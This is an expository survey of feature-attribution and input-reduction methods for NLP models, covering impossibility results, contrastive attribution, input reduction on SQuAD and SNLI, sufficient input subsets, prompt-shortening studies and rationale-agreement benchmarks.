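*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a much more general result, which covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever one model is the sum of others, that model's scores are the sums of theirs. The result concerns a user who relies on a feature's score to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that its output rises as the feature increases, or that it falls. In the worst case, the user's chance of accepting the first claim when it is true and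 the chance of rejecting it when it is false add up to no more than one, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem's two main conditions are that the features are continuous or take many values, and that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behavior near the input is largely independent of the total the scores must add up to. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but linear models don't. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem is relevant to integrated gradients for text. It applies less directly to Shapley values for words that are simply present or absent, although the table shows a similar failure there. Bilodeau and colleagues experimented on tabular data and images, not on text.

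This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores mislead for every trained network. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and correctly gives the direction the output moves for a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. For example, a user who wants to know what happens without the word "great" would delete it, as leave-one-out does.

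### Newer methods for generated text

It can be more useful to ask why a model wrote one token instead of a better one than to ask only why it wrote that token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between the logit of the wrong token a model produced and the logit of a correct alternative. Words with positive scores pushed the model towards the error, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the alternative. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the difference back through the network layer by layer, splitting it among the values that contributed. A modified version of gradient times input computes the scores in one backward pass.

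In one example, a user asked for an itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. In its heatmap, the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, so the prohibition was not making the model less likely to write a comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word had a clearly negative score.

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks covering instructions, long tasks with tools, mathematics and programming. They analysed only the failures where swapping in the alternative token led the model to a correct answer, which made up 17 to 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark. On three of the benchmarks, the heatmap alone was enough to find a reason for most of the analysed failures. In mathematics, many remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores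 through the network's layers. For instance, no word in the prompt explained why a model continued "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" with the wrong digit.

Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough on average to stop the model from making its error, which is good evidence that those tokens mattered. The diagnoses are less secure, because the most common one was that the model had given too little weight to relevant words, and the researchers themselves judged which words were relevant. They also excluded markers, such as the one that opens the text, when scaling their heatmaps, because these often receive very large scores. Otherwise, the darkest item in many heatmaps would be a symbol that means nothing to a reader.

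In longer responses, a prompt sentence may affect the answer only through something the model wrote in between. Walker and Ewetz handle this with an attribution graph. For each generated sentence, they score all earlier sentences with an existing method, set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest to add up to one. They then pass the credit that went to generated sentences back to the prompt.

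Suppose a model answers a two-sentence question by first writing an intermediate step. The step depends 0.9 on sentence A and 0.1 on sentence B, and the answer depends 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.6 on the step. If we count only direct influence, B seems three times as important as A. Dividing the step's 0.6 between A and B according to how much the step depends on each gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and B 0.36. This also avoids the self-attribution fallacy, because the prompt's influence is no longer credited to the model's own words.

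On the maths problems, the graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. It also did better in all 80 of the main deletion-test comparisons. Coverage was still modest, and the highest average for any method and model was 0.635. The graph assumes that influence combines linearly from step to step, and it discards any evidence that a sentence made the response less likely.

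Both approaches need access to the model's internals or at least its probabilities, which companies often withhold. Rezaee and colleagues work from text alone. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a second model to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. They then train a small network to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. They score sentences because they argue that single tokens are ambiguous without the statement around them. The result should be easier to read than a heatmap of words, but they describe it as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence can fit a response well even if the target model would have written the same response without it.

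## Input reduction: deleting the least important words first

If a low score means the model hardly depends on a word, deleting that word should leave the answer unchanged, and repeatedly deleting low-scoring words should eventually leave only the words that matter. Feng and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called input reduction. They reasoned that the remaining words should be important and should match the ones leave-one-out selects, but often neither was true.

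### The procedure

Input reduction starts with an input the model has already answered and aims to keep that answer, whether or not it is correct. The method does not use the ground-truth answer.

1. Score every remaining word for the original prediction, using the gradient estimate.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text.
4. If the prediction is unchanged, return to step 1. Otherwise restore the last word and stop.

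The scores are signed, so the procedure first deletes words that count against the prediction. It rescores the remaining words after every deletion, so a word that looked unimportant at the start can become important later. In question answering, "unchanged" means the model picks exactly the same stretch of the passage. Because reduction preserves the model's predictions, its accuracy on the reduced inputs equals its accuracy on the originals.

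Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can end the process too early, since deleting the second-lowest might have kept the prediction and opened the way to a shorter text. Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest reduced inputs they could find, so they added a beam search, which follows several orders of deletion side by side. With L words left, it considers the

max(1, min(5, L − 3))

lowest-scoring words as candidates for deletion. That allows five candidates for a question of eight words or more, three for a question of six, and only one when four words or fewer remain. Wider beams gave comparable results.

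They shortened only the question in SQuAD and visual question answering, and only the hypothesis in SNLI, leaving the passage, image and premise whole. They chose these tasks because a reader plainly can't tell what to answer from a question of one or two words, but might well get an opinion from a one-word film review. They found similar results with sentiment analysis and quiz questions.

Input reduction left an average of 2.27 words of the question on SQuAD, 2.30 words of the question on visual question answering, and 1.50 words of the hypothesis on SNLI. The model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on visual question answering. These lengths are upper limits on the shortest possible input, because the search doesn't try every combination of words. The counts may also include punctuation, since the procedure can delete or keep the question mark as it would a word. For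 example, it reduced "What did Tesla establish following his Colorado experiments?" to "experiments ?".

### From "Broncos" to "did"

The question about the Broncos' practice ground shows the process step by step. The SQuAD model multiplies the probability that the answer starts at one word by the probability that it ends at another, and picks the stretch of text with the highest product.

| Question | Start | End | Deleted next |
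|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

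The model answered "Stanford University" every time, which is correct for the Broncos. After the first deletion, a reader could no longer answer the question, yet the product of the two probabilities rose from 0.80 to 0.81. The next four deletions changed neither probability by more than 0.02.

The confidence is high only in the first six lines, although Feng and colleagues describe it as high throughout. Deleting "Where" cut the product from 0.84 to 0.20, and the answer stayed the same only because no other stretch of text scored higher. "Where" was clearly important by then. Either deleting any other word would have lowered the product more, or the gradient estimate was wrong about this word.

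In the passage for the Tesla example, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction shortened the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The rise is less surprising given that the procedure first deletes the words that most lower the model's confidence, but it is hard to see how "did" could be a reason for the answer.

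The SNLI example is arguably worse. The premise was "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model labelled this pair a contradiction with confidence 0.977. It kept that label, with confidence 0.706, when the hypothesis was reduced to the single word "dancing", even though the premise describes people dancing. Crowd workers who saw only reduced inputs were much less accurate than those who saw the originals.

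### Necessary words and sufficient words

The words that remain after input reduction can differ from those highlighted in a leave-one-out heatmap, even if both methods work perfectly. Leave-one-out measures whether the prediction depends on a word when all the others are present, while input reduction searches for words that are enough to preserve the prediction on their own.

The invented classifier that added 3 to its logit for "great" or "wonderful", but only once, shows how far apart the two can be. This is what happens when we reduce "a great wonderful film" using exact leave-one-out scores:

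| Text left | Probability of "positive" | Score of "great" | Score of "wonderful" | Score of "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a great wonderful film | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| great wonderful film | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| wonderful film | 0.90 | | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| wonderful | 0.88 | | 0.61 | |

Deleting "great" costs nothing, but it raises the score of "wonderful" from 0 to 0.59. Reduction then deletes "film", the only word that scored above zero in the full text, and stops at "wonderful", because an empty text would have a probability of only 0.27. (The survivor could equally have been "great", since the two adjectives tie and the program has to break the tie somehow.)

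The change in a word's score can be written exactly. Let sᵢ(x) be the leave-one-out score of word i, and x₋ᵢⱼ the text without words i and j. Deleting word j changes the score of word i by

sᵢ(x₋ⱼ) − sᵢ(x) = f(x₋ᵢ) + f(x₋ⱼ) − f(x) − f(x₋ᵢⱼ)

where f is the probability of the original label. For the two adjectives this is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.31 = 0.59. Nothing on the original heatmap gives this number away, since both words score zero there. For "not bad", where the classifier needed both words, the same formula gives −0.76: delete "not", and the score of "bad" drops from 0.76 to nothing.

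Feng and colleagues call this instability second-order sensitivity, which is how much the heatmap changes when the input changes a little. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes. In their QuickBooks example, deleting one word moved "advertisement" from the highest score to the lowest. Researchers had found similar shifts in explanations of image classifiers by searching for input changes that would disrupt the explanation. Input reduction produced them without such a search, by deleting the least important word.

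A heatmap of the full text can miss a fault that appears only after several deletions. It does show the fault in the Broncos question, because the team's name already has the lowest score. But Feng and colleagues point out that leave-one-out would miss the fault if the model began to ignore the name only after a few harmless words were deleted.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, provide evidence that the top-ranked words in ordinary text often aren't sufficient to preserve a model's prediction. They trained an LSTM to predict beer reviewers' aroma ratings, then used a form of reduction to find small sets of words that kept a positive prediction at 0.85 or above. When they gave the network only the same number of top-ranked words from integrated gradients, LIME or a version of leave-one-out that masks each word, its prediction often fell far short of 0.85.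 When they added words from each ranking until the prediction reached 0.85, they needed significantly more words than reduction did.

### Which word goes, and when to stop

The choice of deletion rule affects which words are left. Feng's score, the gradient multiplied by the embedding, has a sign, whereas the norm of the gradient measures only its size. Suppose "slow" lowers the probability of "positive" in a favourable review. A signed rule deletes it early, and the model's confidence rises. An unsigned rule ranks it as important because its effect is large, and may keep it longer than a neutral word like "film". Carter and colleagues discarded signs when they ranked words by integrated gradients, because they summed absolute values across each embedding. This may partly explain why that ranking needed so many words.

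Their own rule is to try deleting each remaining word and choose the deletion that leaves the highest confidence. This is the same as deleting the word with the lowest exact leave-one-out score, because every candidate starts from the same confidence. Unlike Feng's procedure, it measures the effect of each deletion instead of estimating it from a gradient. It takes n(n + 1)/2 runs of the model to reduce a text of n words, so a 120-word review takes 7,260 runs, compared with about 120 forward and backward passes for the gradient. They also replace each deleted word with the average embedding instead of closing the gap, so the remaining words keep their positions.

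Stopping at the first failure can leave too many words, because confidence sometimes dips and then recovers as more of the input is removed. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 and a confidence threshold of 0.7. Stopping when confidence first fell below the threshold would have kept an unnecessarily large set of pixels. Instead, they masked every pixel, then restored pixels in reverse order, and reached 0.704 with a smaller set. Feng's procedure does stop at the first failure, although its beam search helps it find shorter inputs.

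The two tests of success also differ in strictness. Feng and colleagues require only that the prediction stay the same, however far the model's confidence falls. "Did", at 0.91, would pass a threshold of 0.85, but "dancing", at 0.706, and the last line of the Broncos example would not.

Input reduction needs a separate rule for empty text, because a classifier has to label even an empty hypothesis. If that label is "contradiction", a single remaining word may contribute nothing to a prediction of contradiction. Carter and colleagues return no words when the fully masked input already reaches the threshold. They regard such a prediction as a default that no particular part of the input explains. Feng's rule sets no minimum length and makes no comparison with an empty question, so the Tesla example has two possible explanations. The word "did" may have triggered the answer, or the model may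 pick "Colorado Springs experiments" from that passage whatever the question is. Running the model on the passage without a question would show which explanation is right.

### Sufficient input subsets

A single reduced input can also give the impression that the model had only one basis for its prediction. Carter and colleagues therefore look for a collection of what they call sufficient input subsets, S₁ to S_K, which share no words. If x_S is the input with everything outside S masked and τ is the threshold, the collection should meet three conditions:

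- f(x_S) ≥ τ for each subset S in the collection.
- No smaller part of any of these subsets reaches τ by itself.
- The words outside the collection, taken together, do not reach τ.

The method finds one subset, masks it, and searches the rest of the text again until the remaining words are no longer enough for the prediction. On "a great wonderful film" with a threshold of 0.5, the first search finds "wonderful" and the second finds "great". With only "a film" left, the prediction's probability is 0.31, so the search ends. This correctly shows that either adjective was enough, which neither leave-one-out nor one round of reduction revealed. For "not bad", the method would return both words as a single subset.

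The algorithm doesn't fully guarantee the second condition. It ensures that removing any single word from a subset would push the prediction below the threshold, but removing several at once might not. Checking every combination would take too long.

Many of the subsets from beer reviews look sensible. One group consisted of fruit, such as "grapefruit mango pineapple", and another of phrases like "creme brulee exceptional". A convolutional network, which detects short local patterns, also produced "delicious" and "very nice". These may not be specifically about aroma, but they still make sense, so reduction doesn't always end in fragments like "did". A few words can express an opinion in a review, whereas a question usually needs several just to make its topic clear. A high threshold also filters out weak predictions.

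### Shortening prompts for current language models

Interest in shorter inputs has grown since developers began paying for language models by the token. Recent papers report that models give the same output after large parts of their prompts are deleted, but the papers differ in what they delete and in what they count as the same output.

Examples are often the most dispensable part of a prompt. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) gave six open-weight models a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical expressions. They then cut the example with delta debugging, a technique for finding the smallest input that still triggers a software bug. It uses no importance scores, but splits the text into chunks, tries keeping or removing one chunk at a time, and moves to smaller chunks when it can't remove any more. They counted a cut as successful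 only if the model produced identical logical expressions for two test requests, and did so again on a second check.

The procedure removed 65.3 percent of the example's characters on average, ranging from 38.4 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B, which left 223 of 1,749 characters. Labels and logical expressions survived more often than notes on how one request related to the next. But when Alfageeh and colleagues ran each shortened prompt ten more times, only four of the six models matched the original output every time with random sampling switched off, and only three did with some randomness. There were also only two test requests, so a fragment that works for both may fail on another.

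Some of the shortened examples worked only for the model that produced them. With sampling off, 22 of 30 transfers to another model gave output in a usable form, with an average accuracy of 78.1 percent. The version made with Qwen-2.5-32b worked for none of the other five models. Alfageeh and colleagues suspect that very heavy cuts rely on shortcuts specific to one model. That seems closer to the 2018 results than the averages do. However, the models always received the two test requests in full.

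Cutting the user's own message is riskier. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted words by part of speech and checked whether the final answer was correct. These are the percentages for GPT-5.4 on the GSM8K mathematics problems and for GPT-4o on yes/no questions about a passage:

| Words left | Response limit, in tokens | GPT-5.4, mathematics | GPT-4o, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
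| All | 400 | 90.8 | 81.5 |
| All except determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, "to" and modal verbs | 300 | 82.8 | 74.1 |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 200 | 41.5 | 35.7 |
| Nouns and numbers | 150 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| The first 15 of those | 20 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

(The paper lists an August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the endpoint for "GPT-5.4", so the mathematics figures may belong to the older model.) The shrinking response limit makes the decline look steeper than the deletions alone would, especially in the last row, where 20 tokens leave hardly any room for a calculation. But one would expect a sharp drop in mathematics when adjectives and adverbs disappear, because many problems no longer have a definite answer without words like "more" and "fewer".

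Guessing on the yes/no questions would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 5.7 percent means that most responses contained no usable yes or no. GPT-4o may have asked what the user meant, or reached the limit before answering. Feng's 2018 classifiers, by contrast, had to choose a label or a stretch of text whatever the input.

The effect of deleting a fixed share of the lowest-scoring tokens depends on the task and the scoring method. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, scored tokens with a small BERT model and sent only the highest-scoring ones to larger models, including Llama-3 and o3-mini. They compared average task scores and didn't require each answer to stay the same. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy on sentiment fell by 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points under the better of two scoring methods and by 8 to 33 under the other. Accuracy on mathematics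 fell by 43 to 69 points.

The scores did identify useful tokens. o3-mini solved 72.4 percent of the mathematics problems when given the highest-scoring 80 percent of the tokens, 37.3 percent when given a random 80 percent, and 4.0 percent when given the lowest-scoring 80 percent. The contrast was weaker on commonsense questions, where Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still answered 62.5 percent correctly from the lowest-scoring half of the tokens, compared with 88.0 percent from the full text. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the test questions during training, but acknowledge that general knowledge or clues in the answer choices could also explain the result.

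Their method deletes everything in one pass, without scoring the remaining words again. On "a great wonderful film", the three lowest scores are all zero, but deleting those three words together leaves "film" and changes the label. Raiyan and colleagues account for this danger in a bound on how much the model's loss can rise when q tokens go:

rise in loss ≤ C × (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + γ × q(q − 1)/2

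The second term accounts for the extra harm, up to γ per pair, that two deletions can do beyond their separate effects. It grows quickly, since deleting 60 tokens creates 1,770 pairs. They didn't estimate C or γ for any model, so the bound explains why deleting many tokens is risky but can't be used to predict when it will fail.

The shortest prompts come from rewriting. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) had language models condense 60 machine-written prompts, averaging 128 words, to between 4 and 25 percent of their original length, or about five words at the shortest setting. They compared the responses using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and reported averages of 0.88 to 0.90. This test is much looser than requiring identical output, because BERTScore has no natural cutoff and two similar responses can still differ on an important fact. Rewriting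 can also replace a whole phrase with one new word, so it doesn't show which of the original words the model was using.

None of these four papers deletes words from a single question until the answer is about to change, so their percentages can't be compared with Feng's average of two words. The amount removed is also a poor guide to how strange the result is. Adeyemi's filter that keeps only nouns and verbs would reduce "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did Tesla spend Astor money", which anyone can still understand in context. A model that answers it correctly has coped with clumsy English. Similarly, a model that manages with a shorter example still has the full request to answer. But when the question is reduced to "did", there is no way to tell which fact about Tesla it was about.

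## What people can do with the words that remain

A reader who still has the passage might be able to guess the answer even when the question has been cut down to "did". Feng and colleagues tested this on crowd workers in two experiments. For each task, they sampled 200 examples the model had classified correctly and shortened them by input reduction.

In the first experiment, separate groups did the task with the original inputs and with the reduced inputs. In the second, workers chose between the reduced input and an input of the same length made by deleting words at random, so 50 percent means no preference.

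| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on reduced inputs | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| Visual question answering | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |

All figures are percentages except the two SQuAD accuracies. Those are F1 scores, from 0 to 100, that measure the word overlap between a worker's answer and the correct one.

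### Answering from a fragment

The models would have scored 100 in both accuracy columns, because the sample contained only examples they got right and input reduction never changes the answer. The comparison therefore favours the models, since the procedure keeps the model's answer intact without checking whether a person could still answer. If someone instead shortened questions for as long as a person could answer them, the model might fail on the resulting fragments. The beam search also favoured the shortest inputs, which Feng and colleagues thought might be the most meaningless. Workers would presumably have done better with a fragment from halfway through the reduction, such as "Where did practice for the Super Bowl?"

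Even so, people's scores drop very sharply on SQuAD, visual question answering and entailment. If a person's score halves, the removed words included something essential to the task, yet the model still gave the right answer without them.

The results for the other two SNLI classes are less clear. Accuracy on neutral examples fell by less than three points, but it was only 55.40 percent when workers could read the whole hypothesis, so it had little room to fall. A careful reader might also choose "neutral" for a fragment too vague to judge, which would count as correct in this class.

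The result for contradiction is harder to dismiss. If workers had ignored the fragments and assigned the three labels in fixed proportions, their accuracies on the three classes would add up to 100 percent, whatever the proportions. They add up to 141 percent, compared with 208 percent for the original hypotheses. So the fragments helped people choose a label, though not much. Feng and colleagues overstate this when they write that reduced examples "lack information to support the prediction of any label".

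Workers correctly labeled 27.66 percent of the reduced hypotheses in the entailment class, less than the one in three expected from random guessing. They must have favored the other labels, perhaps because a word or two doesn't make a statement that the premise could prove true. In the contradiction class, they correctly labeled 60.60 percent. This suggests that the reduced hypothesis "dancing", which the model called a contradiction of a premise about people dancing, is not a typical case, since a reader would be unlikely to call it a contradiction.

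In visual question answering, the model answered "yellow" both to "What color is the flower?" and to "flower ?". A person might well reply "yes" to the second, or guess that the question was about colour. The experiment can't show how much the remaining words helped people guess, because no group answered questions with randomly deleted words. Some of the 40.60 percent may come from the picture alone.

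### Choosing between two fragments

Feng and colleagues conclude from the second experiment that reduced examples appear almost random to people. This fits the results for SQuAD, contradiction and neutral, where the preference rates are within four percentage points of 50 percent, but not those for visual question answering, where workers chose the reduced question 61.60 percent of the time. If workers had no preference, the rate over 200 independent choices would fall between about 43 and 57 percent in 95 of 100 experiments.

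The entailment rate, 42.31 percent, falls just below that range, which would mean that workers preferred the random words. But the results table doesn't give the number of choices behind each rate. If the 200 SNLI examples were split evenly among the three classes, the range would widen to 38 to 62 percent, and chance could easily explain the entailment result.

A preference rate of 50 percent is ambiguous because workers may find the two fragments equally useless or equally good. This matters for contradiction examples, where workers had no preference for the reduced hypotheses over random ones but labeled them correctly more often than any other kind of reduced input. Visual question answering shows the reverse pattern, with the highest preference rate but an accuracy of only 40.60 percent. When one word remains, the choice may be between words like "dancing" and "street", and it is hard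 to say what a preference for either would mean.

### Questions reduced with BERT and XLNet

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) included the missing comparison group in a later study of question answering, *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*. They asked whether pretrained models would leave fragments that made more sense. They used BERT and a larger model, XLNet, both of which had learned from large amounts of general text before training on questions. DrQA, the SQuAD model Feng and colleagues used, was a recurrent network without such pretraining.

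They deleted whichever word left the model's confidence highest, using a narrower beam search than Feng's. SQuAD questions shrank from an average of 11.54 tokens to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet. People then answered 100 questions of each kind:

| Question shown | Human F1 | Exactly correct answers, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| Reduced with BERT | 41.6 | 32.0 |
| Reduced with XLNet | 37.6 | 26.0 |
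| Words deleted at random | 26.5 | 17.0 |

People score well above zero on questions reduced to random words, because a passage contains only so many things worth asking about and a leftover "who" narrows them to people. When people saw the words BERT kept instead, they recovered 23 percent of the performance they had lost through random deletion. With the words XLNet kept, they recovered 17 percent. The advantage over random words is fairly convincing for BERT, but for XLNet it could be due to chance, since a nine-point gap in exactly correct answers is not unusual with 100 questions per group.

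In one of their examples, the question "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" was reduced to "news", and the model still answered "Classic". Longpre and colleagues call the reduced question nonsensical to humans, and as a question it is. But someone who searched the passage for "news" would find "the restored Classic the United Kingdom's last surviving news cinema" and could make a good guess.

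The most common reduced question on SQuAD was an empty one, at 40 percent of the total. In those cases the model picked its answer from the passage alone, which is one of the two possible explanations for the Tesla example. Empty questions can't test whether the remaining words are meaningful. They also shrink the measured difference between the methods, because random deletion to the same length leaves an empty question too. If 40 percent of the graded questions were empty, the 15-point gap in F1 between BERT's fragments and random ones would be about 25 points on the rest.

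Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining did not make the fragments easier for people to interpret. Their table lists Feng's score of 31.7 as a percentage of exactly correct answers, which puts it level with BERT's 32.0, but Feng and colleagues reported it as F1. The proper comparison is with 41.6 and 37.6, and that makes the pretrained models look better. However, the people in the later study were also better at the original questions. They kept 46 percent of their original score with BERT's fragments and 41 percent with XLNet's, while Feng's workers kept 39 percent. The conclusion roughly survives, though different people answering different questions can't settle a gap of a few points. (People did better with fragments from a BERT model retrained to be less confident about such inputs.)

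### Fragments that look like nonsense

The fact that a fragment looks odd is weak evidence that it is useless to people. In *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) applied input reduction to fact verification with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and described the reduced claims as incomprehensible to humans. Two of their examples differ greatly in how comprehensible they are.

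In one example, the evidence is that epistemology studies the rationality of belief, and the claim is that it has "nothing to do with" that study. The model rejected the claim, even when only the words "nothing do" remained. The fragment is ungrammatical, but it still contains a denial, so a reader forced to choose would probably reject it too.

In the other, the evidence links a suppressed immune system to a lower risk of severe breathing problems in COVID-19 patients. The false claim has "higher" where the true one has "lower". The model rejected the false claim with a confidence of 0.999, and still rejected it with a confidence of 0.904 after it was cut to "is associated". Those two words are good English, but they also appear in the true claim, so no reader could tell from them which claim was meant, even with the evidence.

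Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's fragments also look stranger than Feng's because RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces and their method deletes one piece at a time. "Aristotle tutored Alexander the Great" became "otle tut". A reader with the evidence could probably work out whom this concerns, but few people shown only the fragment would call it meaningful.

### The contrast with leave-one-out

Feng and colleagues ask why input reduction leaves nonsense if leave-one-out selects words that seem reasonable to people. Their two experiments tested only the claim about input reduction. They didn't show their workers the top-scoring leave-one-out words, and relied instead on earlier papers, including one by Li and colleagues, who asked no outside readers.

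A reader judging a heatmap also only has to find the shading sensible, while the workers in the first experiment had to answer from the remaining words. A word like "Broncos" can look right when shaded in the full question but not be enough to answer from on its own.

A fair comparison would take the same number of words from each method and test both sets twice, once shaded in the full question and once on their own. Leave-one-out would probably lose much of its advantage when the words appear on their own. It might keep some of it when they are shaded in the full question, since "did" would be a strange word to highlight in a question about what Tesla spent money on. Agreement with annotators' rationales would be a third test.

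The reduced inputs still don't explain the model's answers to people. A user who sees only "did" can't tell why the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments". But the experiments provide much better evidence that these fragments are poor substitutes for the full text than that people find the words chosen by leave-one-out more meaningful.

### No repeat with current models

A search of recent papers found no repeat of either experiment with language models from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on shortening prompts mostly compares models' outputs with each other or with an answer key. Juston and colleagues list studies of human preference as future work, but these would concern the quality of the responses, not whether the shortened prompts make sense.

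Alfageeh and colleagues describe some of their shortened examples as "highly legible", but they mean legible to other models. The version made with Gemma-2-9b worked for all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7 percent when random sampling was off. A string of labels and logical symbols could produce that accuracy and still mean little to a person who hadn't seen the original.

The results of Adeyemi and colleagues would be the easiest to extend to people. Their GPT-5.4 endpoint solved 41.5 percent of mathematics problems that contained only nouns, verbs and numbers. If people solved about as many, the model would be handling terse wording as people do. If people solved hardly any, the model would be getting answers from words that mean almost nothing to a reader, as Feng's models did. People would also need the option of saying that a problem can't be answered.

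## Whether highlighted words match human judgement

Researchers have to repeat a crowd experiment like Feng's with new workers for each new method. It takes less work to have people mark the evidence in a set of texts once, because a program can then compare these rationales with the top words from any method on any model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets for this purpose, from film reviews to reports of clinical trials.

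### How annotators mark evidence

The words annotators highlight depend partly on their instructions. In e-SNLI, which adds rationales to SNLI, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment and at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction. For a neutral pair, they were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis. Highlighting a premise word in a neutral pair therefore counts against a method, even if the model relied on that word. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) includes a contradiction about an adult, in which annotators highlighted only "holds a stick" in the premise and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis.

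Rationales also differ in completeness. An annotator may stop after finding enough evidence for a label, so a method that picks an equally good word later in the text loses credit. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired people to mark all the evidence in part of the film-review data and in part of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. For the clinical trials, they used medical doctors.

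Some annotators choose a label themselves before marking the words that support it, while others are given the label. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses both kinds of rationale for film-review sentences. In one set, about eight crowd workers per sentence decided whether it was positive or negative, then marked the words that had supported their choice. In the other, two native speakers with linguistic training already knew the correct label and marked the words that supported it. Annotators who know the label may find supporting words that played no part in anyone's first impression.

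### Overlap, chance and disagreement

Suppose a method picks three words, an annotator marks four, and they share two. Together they have chosen five distinct words, so the intersection over union is 2/5, or 0.40. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of choices, 4/7, or 0.57. For a single text, either number can be calculated from the other:

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

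The higher figure therefore doesn't indicate better agreement. In their benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues count a partial match only when the intersection over union exceeds 0.5, so this method's result doesn't count as a match.

Whether 0.57 is good depends on how easy it was to achieve by luck. Three words chosen at random from a short text will probably include some that the annotator marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the share of words on which the two agree, including words that neither chose, with the share expected by chance:

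κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a text of 20 words, the method and the annotator both choose two words and both leave out 15, so they agree on 17. Their agreement is 0.85, compared with 0.71 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.48. In a text of eight words, the same choices give a much lower kappa.

| | 8-word text | 20-word text |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the method | 0.57 | 0.57 |
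| Average F1 of three random words | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Kappa of the method | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Brandl and Eberle chose kappa over F1 for this reason.

Other measures use the whole ranking, so nobody has to decide how many words count as highlighted. Average precision takes the share of marked words in the ranking down to each word the annotator marked, then averages those shares. If the annotator marked two words and the method ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the share of words that annotators marked, or somewhat more in short texts. In Atanasova's data, a random ranking scored 0.079 on film reviews, which average 835 tokens, and 0.573 on tweets, where annotators marked about half the tokens. A score of 0.55 would therefore be excellent on the reviews but worse than random on the tweets.

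People also disagree with each other, so it would be odd to expect a method to agree with them much better than they agree among themselves. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for the datasets they could check. For three of these, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote, which raises the figure. Brandl and Eberle had three people mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and the average kappa between pairs was only 0.36. One claim, "The polar bear population has been growing", gave no place or period, so the annotators had to guess which statistics were relevant.

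### Benchmarks from 2019 and 2020

DeYoung and colleagues trained classifiers that combined BERT with an LSTM and an attention layer, then compared three kinds of word scores with the rationales. They measured agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision. CoS-E contains multiple-choice common-sense questions, and MultiRC contains questions that require several sentences of a passage to answer.

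| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
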